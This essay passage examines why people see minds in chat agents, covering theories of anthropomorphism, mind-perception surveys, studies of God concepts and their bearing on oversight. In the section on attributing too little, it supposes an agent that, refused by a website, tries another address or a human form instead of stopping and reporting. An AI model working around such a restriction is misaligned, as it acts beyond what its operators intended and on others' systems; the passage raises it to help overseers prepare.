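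The cues also cannot fully explain why a chatbot seems like someone, because people in different countries reacted differently to the same chatbot. On a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike, the average rating was 3.98 in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, but 3.29 in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. What people had heard about AI may explain some of this gap, since expectations had a large effect in the experiments on agency detection. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently.

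Premise 2 is still fairly well supported. Infants respond to contingent behaviour before they can hold a conversation, adults pay attention to it when they judge a chatbot, and a chat agent shows it in every reply.

### Macrine's "embodied hijack"

*The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) argues that the rule of thumb linking fluent language to minds is far older than any one person's experience. Throughout human evolution, everything that could hold a conversation was a living body that had to keep itself alive, could be hurt, and lasted through time. The brain therefore evolved to treat conversation as a sign of such a creature. Chat agents are the first things to converse at length without being alive.

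Macrine considers some apparent exceptions, like puppets, masks, writing and recorded voices. In each case a living person supplied the words, and none of them could keep up a conversation without that person. She also repeats the argument that early humans gained by over-detecting agents, which the evidence on HADD does not support. Her main idea doesn't depend on that argument, which is about ambiguous noises rather than conversations.

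It matters whether the rule is learned or inherited. Someone who learned from experience that fluent language comes from minds should be able to unlearn it by spending time with chat agents. On Macrine's account, this knowledge changes what users say about the agent but does not reach the part of the mind that responds to it during a conversation. She makes three predictions and says what would count against each:

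- The impression of an agent will persist even after users learn that the system has no mind. Macrine would have to revise the theory if studies that followed users over time found them attributing less agency to chat agents, even in the middle of a conversation.
- The impression will grow as systems become more fluent and responsive. It would count against this if people anthropomorphized better models no more than worse ones.
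- Users' reactions will come apart from their stated beliefs. It would count against this if changing people's beliefs about AI also led them to attribute fewer mental states to it while they were talking to it.

Macrine also outlines an experiment in which two groups would use the same model, one through plain text and the other through a synthetic voice that calls itself "I". Participants would first confirm that they understood the system to be a language model with no inner life. The researchers would then ask them whether it had a mind and measure how they treated it, including how quickly they corrected its errors and how much they told it about themselves. If she is right, both groups will give similar answers, but the voice group will treat the system more like someone.

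She has not run this experiment, and the existing evidence only partly tests her theory. In an experiment with 2,165 people, Cohn and colleagues, whom Macrine cites, found that adding a synthetic voice increased anthropomorphism. In the second study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people who knew they were talking to a language model rated it as more humanlike when it had a more human style. Both results fit her second prediction, but they would also fit a learned rule, or almost any theory in which more human cues make a stronger impression.

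Two features of the theory make it harder to test. Macrine allows that training and exposure may weaken the inherited expectation in some people, so a modest decline with experience would not clearly refute the theory. She also limits it to conversational systems and excludes those that combine a language model with persistent memory or tools. Many chat agents of late 2026 have both, including those that most need overseeing. Yet one of her tables lists memory across sessions as a cue that should make a system seem more like someone.

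Studying children who grow up with chat agents may be the best way to test whether people learn or inherit the tendency to treat fluent language as a sign of a mind. These children will have met fluent machines from the start, so the tendency should be weaker in them than in their parents if it is learned, but not if it is inherited.

### The need to explain and predict

Willard and Russell-Wilks think people infer gods when something important has no simpler explanation. In their example, people make sense of a ruinous storm by seeing it as the anger of some being. This also gives them hope of doing something about it, because they know from experience that angry people calm down when pleased. They then have to work out what pleases this being, and over generations their guesses can grow into a religion.

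On this theory, working out what somebody believes or wants takes effort rather than happening automatically. People who worry about what the other person in a conversation is thinking can lose track of the conversation. Religious believers get better at thinking about a god's mind through practice.

People also drop these explanations when a mechanical one becomes widely available. Most people now attribute disease to germs and weather to physical causes. According to Willard and Russell-Wilks, rainmaking rituals in China went out of fashion because people adopted a different idea of what causes rain, not because anyone had shown that the rituals failed.

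This suggests that engineers should see less of a mind in chat agents than novices do, and that explaining how the agents work should weaken the impression of a mind. How much it does so would depend on which question the explanation answers. In the 1930s the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described a case among the Azande, a people of central Africa, in which a granary collapsed on some of them. They already knew that termites had caused the collapse when he pointed it out. They blamed witchcraft for the granary falling at that moment and on those people.

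When a chat agent refuses a request or deletes a paragraph, a user can partly explain it by saying "It thought I meant last year's figures," which also suggests what to type next. She may know that the agent produces its text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next, but that doesn't explain why it refused this request or deleted that paragraph.

In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* calls treating AI like a person a "coping strategy" for something so opaque that even its engineers often cannot explain a particular decision it made. Experts may not have a much better way to make sense of it.

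In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) present a general theory of anthropomorphism with three factors. The first is that knowledge about humans comes easily to mind, so people readily apply it to other things. The second is the desire to understand and predict how something behaves, which they call effectance motivation. The third is the desire for company. In Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, Epley illustrates effectance motivation with a driver who thinks nothing of the car when it starts, but attributes a mind to it and gets angry at it when it doesn't.

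In a series of experiments, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues found that people attributed more of a mind to gadgets that seemed unpredictable (*Making sense by making sentient*, 2010).

In the infant studies, the object seemed like an agent because it responded reliably. Reliability alone isn't enough, though, since nobody takes a car for someone because it starts every time the driver turns the key. Watson suggested that infants from about four months prefer things that respond often but not perfectly, which would direct them towards people and away from, say, their own reflections. A chat agent partly fits this description, because it replies to every message but the user can't tell in advance what it will say.

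If people explain unpredictable behavior by looking for a mind, some failures could make an agent seem more like someone, which would complicate oversight. An agent that ignores an instruction for no obvious reason might seem stubborn or devious, where a calculator would just seem broken. Weizenbaum expected the opposite, that users would think less of a program after enough odd replies. Perhaps people are more likely to suspect a motive behind a sensible reply to the wrong question than behind a nonsensical reply, which shows that the program has not understood.

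### The wish for company

Epley's group tested the third factor in three studies published in 2008. In the first, chronically lonely people were more inclined to see human qualities in things like gadgets and animals, or to believe in religious agents like God. In the other two, the researchers made some participants feel lonely and found similar effects. The third study also indicated that other unpleasant feelings did not have the same effect as loneliness. As the researchers put it in Chicago Booth, loneliness "does not turn atheists into fundamentalists", though it may nudge both believers and nonbelievers towards religious belief.

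Jennifer Bartz and two colleagues replicated and extended this work in 2016. They found that reminding people of their social connections can reduce anthropomorphism, as one would expect from the theory.

Willard and Russell-Wilks consider loneliness less important than the other two factors for explaining gods. It could easily matter more for chat agents, because a chat agent answers at any hour and can ask how the day went, whereas a lonely person who sees human qualities in an alarm clock has to imagine the whole relationship. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76.2% of participants said they would prefer an even more humanlike AI system. This does not show that they wanted company, since a more humanlike system might also be easier to use.

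If loneliness is the main reason people attribute minds to chat agents, people who use them as companions may be the most affected. An engineer who spends all day among colleagues reviewing an agent's code would have less reason to see it as a friend, but just as much reason to want to predict its behavior.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the predictions and lists the learned rule and Macrine's inherited rule on separate rows. Some entries are inferences, because not all the researchers discussed chat agents or addressed every question.

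| Explanation | Novices and experts | Explaining how the agent works | Lonely users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule that fluent replies come from minds | The impression fades with experience of chat agents | Helps if users come to see fluent replies as weaker evidence of a mind | No special effect |
| Inherited rule (Macrine) | Experience does not make the impression fade | Changes what users say, but hardly changes how they react | No special effect |
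| Need to explain and predict | Experts see less of a mind if they can predict the agent better | Helps if it lets users predict the agent | No special effect |
| Wish for company | No difference among people who are equally lonely | Little effect | Lonely users see more of a mind |

Researchers have tested the predictions about novices and experts only indirectly, by asking people how much they use AI. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference in anthropomorphism between heavier and lighter users. Reinecke's *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* describes other research in which frequent users anthropomorphized chatbots more. Neither result suggests that the impression fades with experience, which counts somewhat against the learned rule. But people who anthropomorphize chatbots more may choose to use them more, and comparing different users at one time cannot show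 how any user's impression changed.

Someone can talk to a chat agent every day without knowing how it works. Even expertise does not always prevent the impression that the agent is someone. Reinecke recalls Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that LaMDA, a language model he was testing, was sentient. His case alone does not show how engineers usually react.

The evidence described here doesn't cover explaining how a chatbot works, only the weaker step of telling people that they are talking to a machine. Most participants in the ten-country study knew this and still rated the chatbot as humanlike, though a person can call something humanlike without believing that it has a mind. Macrine's proposed experiment would not show whether explaining the mechanism makes a difference, because everyone in it would receive the same briefing. It would also need a group that receives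 no briefing and a group that learns how the model produces its replies.

The prediction about lonely users has the best experimental support, but the 2008 studies tested it with gadgets, animals and gods. A survey of chat-agent users would be a weaker test. If lonely users saw more of a mind in their agents, loneliness might have made them look for company, or finding company in an agent might have led them to spend less time with friends and become lonely.

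## Which mental capacities people attribute, and when this is too much

Premise 3 is that users attribute more mind to chat agents than the evidence warrants. But people attribute some mental capacities to them more than others. In surveys, most people think a chat agent can reason and remember to some extent, and few think it feels much. Participants in one American study even rated AI systems below an ant for planning and self-control, which is too low for a chat agent of late 2026. If people mean what they tell researchers, premise 3 is true of some users but not of the average one.

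### Two dimensions of mind

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) tested psychologists' earlier assumption that things simply have more or less mind. It used online surveys about 13 characters: seven living humans (a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a man, a woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent), a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities, such as the capacity to feel pain. Respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters and marked on a five-point scale which of the two had more of the capacity. They completed 2,399 surveys.

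The researchers then averaged the ratings and looked for capacities whose scores varied together across characters. For example, characters that scored high on hunger usually also scored high on fear, whatever they scored on self-control. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such patterns, sorted the capacities into two groups. Gray and colleagues named the first group "experience"; it includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and joy. They named the second "agency"; it consists of self-control, morality, memory, recognizing emotions, planning, communication and thought. Some later researchers call a similar group "intelligence", which is harder to confuse with the "agency" in agency detection.

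Respondents rated healthy adults highest in both experience and intelligence, and a dead woman close to zero on both. According to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), they saw a baby as high in experience but low in intelligence, and God as the reverse. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that they placed a robot between a chimpanzee and a five-year-old on intelligence, and about level with the dead woman on experience.

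The older idea that beings simply have more or less mind was nearly right, since a single factor accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and the second added only 8%. The two dimensions can separate, but this was clear only from the ratings of characters like God and the baby. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argue that the dimensions may describe how people tell different beings apart rather than how they divide up mental life itself.

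People respond differently to the two kinds of capacity. Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death. The answers correlated much more strongly with intelligence (0.82) than with experience (0.22). When they asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the answers correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with intelligence (0.26). People may therefore be readier to blame a chat agent if they think it can plan, and more reluctant to hurt it if they think it can suffer.

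### A god and a chat agent

People attribute more intelligence than experience to chat agents, rather as they do to God. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults to rate from 1 to 100 how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. The average rating was 59 for states related to intelligence, such as knowing and planning, and 12 for states related to experience, such as fear and happiness. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, surveyed 529 people and found that they rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots but below adults on thinking, and below everything else in the survey except robots on experience.

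Ladak and colleagues found that participants rated a corporation high in intelligence and low in experience, the same profile people give to chat agents and gods. People probably give this profile to anything that seems to pursue goals without having a body that could feel pain, so the shared profile is weak evidence that they think about chat agents as they think about gods.

The mental capacities people attribute to God also depend on who is surveyed. About 70% of the respondents to the 2007 survey were Christian. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, found the same two dimensions among Americans and Canadians, but three in Fiji, one of which concerned social relationships. Many of their Fijian participants were Hindus, who ritually feed, bathe and clothe their gods, which suggests that they believe their gods can feel.

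The comparison between God and chat agents is weaker for oversight than for mental capacities. Believers commonly hold that God knows everything and is never wrong, so they would take any disagreement with God as their own mistake. Few users think this of a chat agent, and users can check many of its answers against another source. Users also get a reply to every message, whereas a believer usually has to work out whether an event was an answer from God. The intelligence attributed to God in the 2007 survey also included a capacity for morality, and an agent can be good at finding facts without having that capacity.

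Some people ask chatbots for moral advice. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) suggests that chatbots might appeal to religious people because they seem to know almost everything, have no visible body, and are available at any hour for a private conversation that feels free of judgment. In two surveys with a total of 695 Americans, those who prayed and attended services more often asked chatbots for moral advice more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33).

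Religious participants seem to ask chatbots for moral advice more often mainly because they seek moral advice more in general, rather than because chatbots resemble God. They also sought it more often from 13 other sources, none of them religious, and this accounted for most of the link between religiosity and asking chatbots. They anthropomorphized chatbots slightly more too, but that explained nothing further once the researchers controlled for the other factors. Religious people do not seem to be keener on AI in general, since *God or the Machine* (2026) links higher religiosity to more negative attitudes towards it. People can dislike AI's role in society and still ask a chatbot for moral advice.

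### Does thinking about God make people accept AI advice?

In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) found across eight experiments with 2,462 people that reminding people of God made them more willing to consider AI recommendations on subjects including films, food, mutual funds and dental treatment. Some participants wrote about what God meant to them, while patients in a dental clinic's waiting room heard either religious or secular music, according to Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*. Cutright says in that article that people still preferred human advisers overall, but that the split came closer to 50/50.

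They propose that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans are fallible, so human advice loses some of its advantage. They also tested whether people accept AI because it seems mysterious in the way God does, and found no support for this. Because their explanation does not involve seeing a mind in the AI, the effect has little bearing on premise 3, even if it is real.

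Thinking about God may not make people more accepting of AI in decision-making. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely repeated the five original online experiments. None of the effects differed significantly from zero. FORRT's database of replications lists four of them, under *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, as correlations of 0.03 or less. A correlation of 0.03 accounts for less than a tenth of one percent of the differences between people's answers.

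In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) suggest that whether the effect appears might depend on how well participants follow the instructions meant to make them think about God, and on what they already think of AI. Both explanations are plausible, because a participant who types only a few careless words about God has hardly thought about the subject, and attitudes to AI changed a good deal after ChatGPT came out. But these explanations came after a failed replication, so they need to be tested in a new experiment. Even if they are right, a claim that holds only for attentive people with certain attitudes to AI is much narrower than the original one.

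Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they say they cannot tell why the effects disappeared. Karataş and Cutright also say their results fit data on the use of automated financial advisers among 53,563 people in 21 countries. Such data cannot show that thinking about God is the cause, since religious and less religious people differ in many other ways. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports two attempts, with 1,104 participants, to replicate a similar finding from 2015, that reminders of God make people take more risks. Neither found the effect, although all nine studies in the 2015 paper had. For now, there is no good reason to think that reminding users of God would change how they oversee an AI.

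### What people attribute to AI systems

In the broadest comparison, Ladak and colleagues asked 975 people in the United States to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a plate to an adult human. Each participant saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 of the 26 and rated them from 0 to 100. For intelligence, participants rated how far each one could make plans and work towards goals, and how far it could exercise self-control. For experience, they rated how far it could feel pain and pleasure.

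The AI systems' average intelligence scores ranged from 22 to 39, compared with 4 for a rock and 94 for an adult human. All of them scored above the inanimate objects and below an ant. Cicero, a program Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, scored highest, and Jennie, a robot puppy, scored lowest. Jennie scored highest of the AIs on experience, but its score was only 17, far below the ant's. ChatGPT's experience score did not differ significantly from the rock's.

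Stone's participants rated ChatGPT's thinking above that of animals, but Ladak and colleagues' participants rated its intelligence below an ant's. The two studies asked different questions, which probably explains much of the difference. A chatbot that answers questions seems to know a great deal but does not obviously plan anything, whereas an ant builds a nest. Ladak and colleagues described another system, AgentGPT, as breaking goals into subtasks and carrying them out autonomously, and participants rated it slightly higher than ChatGPT. Many chat agents of late 2026 fit AgentGPT's description better than ChatGPT's. People's ratings may rise as they learn this, but participants in this study judged systems from a short text, and several of the systems were unfamiliar to them.

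*Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) reports four experiments with models including ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude, in which some participants read short examples of a chatbot's replies and others chatted with it themselves. Afterwards people attributed more intelligence to the chatbot, and in some cases more capacity for experience, according to QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026). Reading examples sometimes had a larger effect than chatting. The researchers think this is because many people who chatted asked plain factual questions, as they would with a search engine, while the examples showed the chatbot's humor and creativity.

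A rise in ratings after exposure can be reasonable. Someone who sees a chatbot solve a problem for the first time should think more of its intelligence afterwards. Raising the rating for experience is harder to justify, because a funny reply is weak evidence that a chatbot can feel pleasure or pain. Overseers should also notice how much the ratings depended on the choice of examples, because a developer's demonstration is made up of chosen examples and may leave a stronger impression than a week of routine use would.

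People with more prior exposure to chatbots attributed more mind to them, which again gives no sign that the impression fades with use. Researchers had previously linked loneliness to anthropomorphism of gadgets, animals and gods. In his doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs reports that lonelier people attributed more capacity for experience to language models but not more intelligence, and that the link depended on how much they had used such models before. This fits the idea that lonely people want company, since a companion who feels nothing offers little of it. It also suggests that loneliness need not make people overrate a chat agent's competence.

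Stone gave people news stories that described language models either in human terms or as computation, and the wording made no difference to the capacities they attributed to the models. In the virtual forests, by contrast, expectations strongly affected people's reports of agents. One story may be too little to change an opinion that people have formed over months.

### Why surveys about consciousness disagree

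In the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 75% of participants rated a chatbot as conscious. When Colombatto and colleagues asked Americans in the summer of 2024 whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences, the median answer was 6 on a scale from 1 (clearly not) to 100 (clearly yes). These results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers asked different people different questions and summarized the answers differently.

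About 43% of Colombatto's participants chose 1, the lowest possible answer, so 57% thought there was at least some possibility of consciousness. From the same data, a journalist could truthfully report that most Americans think ChatGPT might be conscious, or that the typical American rates its consciousness at 6 out of 100. The first report counts everyone who answered above 1, while the second uses the median, which is the answer of the person in the middle.

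The word "conscious" is also ambiguous. In their 2007 survey, Gray and colleagues described it as being capable of "having experiences and being aware of things", and their supplement shows that ratings for it were linked almost equally to experience and intelligence (loadings of 0.71 and 0.69). Someone who calls a chatbot conscious may therefore mean only that it keeps track of the conversation. Colombatto's scale mentioned conscious experiences, which points people towards feeling. Even fewer people agree when the question is narrower. In a nationally representative American survey cited by Ladak and colleagues, which defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, 10% said that ChatGPT was sentient.

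The samples differed too. Many of Schimmelpfennig's participants lived in countries where ratings of humanlikeness tended to be higher than in the United States, and all of them had just chatted with the system. Colombatto's participants all lived in the United States and did not chat with ChatGPT during the study. They read a short description of it, and about half had also received advice under its name on which countries have larger populations. All these differences would tend to raise the first figure, but no one has varied them one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

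A rating of 6 is ambiguous. One person might choose it because she thinks there is a 6% chance that ChatGPT is conscious, and another because he is certain that it is faintly conscious, which is a much stronger claim.

### What makes an attribution excessive

We can judge an attribution by what the system can really do or by the evidence available to the user. The two standards usually give the same result, but not always. A user who relies on a chat agent with an excellent record on tax questions, and then gets one wrong answer, was unlucky rather than credulous. The evidence is the better standard for judging users, because nobody can just look up which capacities a system has.

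Dennett's intentional stance suggests how to apply this standard. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, people make predictions from its physical state and the laws of nature. In the design stance, they assume it will work as its designer intended, so they can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without opening it. In the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent. They work out what it should believe, given what it has been able to learn, and what it should want, given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Chess players do this when they face a computer, because tracing the program's calculations would take far too long.

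Dennett went further and held that a system whose behavior people can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and desires, since there is no deeper fact about what it believes. Critics object that even a thermostat would then believe that the room is cold and want it warmer. Dennett accepted that a thermostat and a person differ only in degree, but many philosophers think that belief requires something more, such as a connection to conscious experience.

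An overseer can use the stance without settling that dispute. For practical purposes, an attribution is excessive when it leads someone to expect things that the system's record does not support. A user who thinks an agent "wants to finish the report" will expect it to try another database if the first one is down, and it often will. If the user also thinks the agent wants this "because it cares about my career", they will expect it to speak up about an unrelated mistake that could get them fired, and there may be no evidence that it would.

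*Goal-directed behavior* is the easiest capacity to defend attributing to systems of 2026. A chat agent can take an objective, plan steps towards it, detect that one has failed and try another. If pursuing a goal means persisting towards it by varied means, the agent pursues goals. The best argument against saying so is that its goals come from training and a user's instructions, and a slightly different instruction can replace them. That is a good reason not to infer lasting ambitions from one task, but the behavior within the task is still goal-directed, just as an employee working towards a manager's target is pursuing a goal.

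*Understanding* is more disputed. One reason to attribute it is that AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that had defeated people for decades, so they cannot have copied the proofs. They can also explain an idea, apply it to a new case and find the flaw in somebody else's use of it, and teachers accept much the same evidence from students. The philosopher John Searle gave the classic argument against it in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to the symbols that come in. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands nothing. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols can never be enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only one component, and that the understanding, if there is any, belongs to the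 whole system.

Searle's argument would apply however well the system performed, so it doesn't help an overseer predict errors. A more useful concern is that abilities that usually occur together in a person may not do so in a chat agent. Someone who can explain an accounting rule can usually apply it, and people expect the same of machines. In practice, over-attributing understanding means inferring from one success that the agent will succeed at whatever a person with the same ability could do.

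*Consciousness* differs from the other capacities because it might not affect anything a user could observe. People who think it depends on how a system processes information, not on what the system is made of, have no reason to rule it out for machines, and current systems share some abilities with conscious creatures, such as using information from many sources to guide flexible behavior. But a model that has learned from human writing would produce fluent descriptions of feelings whether or not it had any, so these descriptions are the least reliable evidence of consciousness, even though they are the most striking. Chat agents also lack the living body that Macrine and others consider essential.

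*The Re-Enchanting Machine* (2026) notes that scientists have no reliable markers for telling whether an AI system is conscious, and that it is also unclear what consciousness would mean for something built so differently from a brain. Under such uncertainty, it argues, attributing some degree of mind to AI may be "appropriate epistemic humility" rather than a mistake. On this view, attribution becomes a problem when it is inflexible, when it impairs the person's life, or when a company exploits it for profit. This seems right, but humility supports only a modest probability that AI has a mind, not the conviction that one's own chat agent is unhappy. It also counts against being certain that AI has no mind. If Colombatto's median of 6 is read as a probability, it is hard to call excessive.

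*Accountability* means having to answer for an action and bear the consequences. The case for extending it to AI is that an agent may do something nobody told it to do and its developer could not foresee, which leaves no obvious person to blame. Societies already hold corporations accountable, although corporations feel nothing, and some people seem ready to hold machines accountable too. Ladak and colleagues asked people how wrong it would be for various AI systems and animals to harm someone, and how much each would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. A self-driving Tesla averaged 55 out of 100, about the same as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat. The researchers acknowledge that their questions may not fully separate blame for the machine from blame for its makers.

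A corporation, however, has money to lose and managers who will change its conduct to avoid losing more, whereas a chat agent has no assets, and there is no established way to punish it that would repair the harm or deter the next one. Blaming it could also shield the people who could have prevented the harm. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports an experiment with about 100 people, in which participants led to see more mind in an AI blamed it somewhat more and its company somewhat less. Both effects were small, and they were statistically significant only because the researchers tested for a difference in one direction, so the finding needs to be replicated. Still, treating a chat agent as accountable in 2026 would be a mistake, however intelligent it is. The people who build, deploy and supervise it are responsible.

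### Attributing too little

If we judge attributions by how well they predict behavior, people can also attribute too little. An overseer who thinks of a chat agent as a fancy autocomplete will expect bad sentences and check for them. She may not expect the agent to look for a workaround when it is denied access.

A company might ask a chat agent to collect figures from a public website, and the site might refuse the agent's request. The company would want the agent to stop and report the problem. The agent might instead try a different address or fill in a form meant for human visitors, and so do something on somebody else's website that nobody at the company intended.

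This would be surprising from the design stance, because an ordinary program halts with an error message when it meets a restriction. The intentional stance makes it easier to foresee. If an agent is trying to complete a task and has several ways to do it, blocking one gives it a reason to try another. An overseer who thinks this way will ask what else the agent could reach, and whether its instructions make clear that it should stop at a restriction rather than look for a way around it.

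Vague instructions or gaps in monitoring could lead to a workaround like this whatever anyone believed about the agent's mind, so it would not prove that the overseer had underestimated the agent's mental capacities. Concluding that the agent resented the restriction or meant to do harm would also be over-attribution, because pursuing the task too persistently would be enough to explain the workaround.

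Under-attribution can also weaken oversight. Someone who is sure that a chat agent understands nothing may reject its warning about a design flaw, and so make an error that oversight is meant to prevent. This under-reliance is harder to detect than a deleted file, because people rarely report good advice they didn't use.

An overseer does not have to believe that an agent will evade a restriction in order to prepare for it. As with the rustle in the leaves, a small chance can justify the precaution. Suppose blocking the ways around the restriction takes one hour and always works, while cleaning up after a workaround takes 50 hours. Blocking them is worthwhile whenever the chance of a workaround is above 2%, so an overseer can think the agent will almost certainly stop when told to and still have good reason to spend the hour.

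## Professed belief and actual reaction

In surveys, most people say that chat agents do not feel much. But they give this answer when asked to think about the question, and they may react differently while busy using an agent. A developer who says that her coding assistant is just software may still type "sorry" after sending it the wrong file. Perhaps surveys underestimate how much of a mind people attribute to chat agents, or people can apologize to something without attributing a mind to it. Psychologists faced a similar puzzle in the 1990s, when they compared what people said about God with how they understood stories about God.

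### The boy in the river

In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) asked university students of various religions and none to assume that God exists and describe God. Of the 18 who completed the questionnaire, 17 said that God knows everything, and 17 said that God can do several mental tasks at once. Of the 16 who answered a question about where God is, 12 said everywhere, three said nowhere, one said in many places at once, and none said in one place at a time.

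The students also listened to eight short stories. In one, a boy swimming alone in a river gets his leg stuck between two rocks and prays for help. God is answering somebody else's prayer in a distant part of the world, but before long pushes a rock aside and frees him. After each story, the students heard a list of statements and had about two seconds to say whether each one had been in the story. Some were plain facts, such as that the boy was alone. Others gave God human limitations, such as "God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy." The story does not include this, and a God who can do several things at once would not need to finish one prayer before answering the next.

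The students were right about 86.2% of the plain facts but only 38.8% of the statements about God. So they usually remembered a limitation that the story had not mentioned. The correct answer about God was always "no", so anyone who tended to say "yes" when unsure would have done especially badly on these statements. But when 13 others rewrote four of the stories in their own words, 12 of them added at least one limitation without any prompting. In a story about a jet landing near two singing birds, for instance, one wrote that God couldn't hear the birds over the noise.

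Another group heard the same stories about Uncomp, an imaginary computer of the year 4093. Its sensors cover the whole earth, it has no particular location, and it can do many things in many places at once. Fourteen of the 15 participants answered every question correctly in a quiz on these facts. Minutes later, they were right about only 49.1% of the statements that gave Uncomp human limitations, and some remembered it moving, which they had just learned it could not do. Someone who can correctly explain how a chat agent works might similarly fail to use that knowledge during a task.

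In another experiment, about 80 students had the printed stories in front of them and could take as long as they liked. Barrett and Keil varied the main character and what they told the students beforehand. The table gives accuracy on statements about the main character as a percentage of accuracy on the plain facts.

| Main character | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|
| Superman | 46.1% |
| God, after an instruction to think of God as radically different from a human | 55.9% |
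| God, with no special instruction | 62.2% |
| God, after a questionnaire about God's powers | 76.6% |
| Three invented beings, with a description of their powers to consult | 92.5% |

The general instruction that God is radically different from a human did not help. The group given the detailed description of the invented beings made almost none of the errors and did significantly better than all the other groups.

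Barrett and Keil's participants already thought of God as an agent with a mind, and they gave that agent human limits. The closest parallel is a user who knows that a chat agent never gets tired but hesitates to ask it for a tenth revision. A user who denies that the agent has a mind but worries about hurting its feelings shows a wider gap between belief and reaction than Barrett and Keil measured.

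### The story or the reader?

Barrett and Keil concluded that people have at least two ideas of God, and use one for discussing theology and another for following a story. Many researchers added that people fall back on the humanlike idea under "cognitive pressure", because the abstract one takes more effort. Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, points out that readers with the text in front of them and no time limit still made the errors, which he attributes to the wording. In the story, *though* God was answering another prayer far away, God helped the boy *before long*. "Though" makes sense here only if being busy elsewhere would normally delay his help, so readers who infer that God handles one prayer at a time may simply be understanding the sentence correctly.

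The students who read about the invented beings saw much the same wording and made few mistakes, so the wording does not force anyone into the error. Westh replies that the description in front of them counteracted the wording. He suggests repeating the experiment without the suggestive words, though he expects some of the effect to remain, because stories in general encourage people to imagine humanlike characters.

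In *The Embodied God*, Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues (2019) used single statements instead of stories. They asked Christians to answer "true" or "false" to each statement according to Christian theology, as quickly and accurately as they could. Some statements had the same answer for God as for a person. Others had different answers, such as "God is at my church when He is not at other churches", which is false of God in Christian theology but would be true of anyone with a body. In the first experiment, 127 adults were slower and less accurate on the statements whose answers differed. To check that these sentences weren't just harder, Barlev and colleagues replaced "God" with "my priest" in a later experiment, and the disadvantage disappeared.

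This is good evidence that a learned idea of God exists alongside an older idea of a person and that the two interfere. But the interference was fairly small. In a replication with 19 students, accuracy on statements about God's physical nature fell from 94.9% to 90.0% when the two ideas conflicted. People trying to apply what they have learned mostly succeed. The error rate was much higher in 1996, probably in large part because of the stories.

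Averages also hide large differences between people. Shtulman and Rattner (2018), in *Theories of God*, note that accuracy in the 1996 experiments ranged from 27% to 91%. They asked 275 students which of 12 human properties God has, from thinking to sneezing, and the answers ranged from none to all 12. If someone says that God sits down and gets wet, her reaction matches her professed belief when she imagines God in one place. Likewise, a user who says that a chat agent has feelings is acting consistently with that belief when he apologizes to it.

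Westh's explanation is hardly more reassuring about chat agents than Barrett and Keil's. If words like "though" can make people think of God as a person, a chat agent gives similar cues in almost every reply when it writes "I think" or "let me check".

### Politeness to a computer

In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon proposed that people can treat a computer politely without thinking of it as a person. They drew on Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), who used "mindless" to describe actions that look thoughtful but follow a familiar script and ignore relevant details. In the best-known experiment from the 1978 study, somebody asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the favor was small, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason, even though everyone in the queue had to make copies. Nass and Moon argue that a computer with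 a few social cues triggers scripts in the same way, and that anthropomorphism cannot explain these polite responses.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments on politeness. If a teacher asks you how the lesson went, you will probably be kinder than if somebody else asks. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether people extend this courtesy to machines. A computer taught each participant some facts about American culture, gave a test, and praised its own teaching. The participant then rated the computer, either on the same machine, on an identical one elsewhere, or on paper. Those who answered on the same machine rated it higher. There were two experiments, one with text and one with a voice, each with 30 participants.

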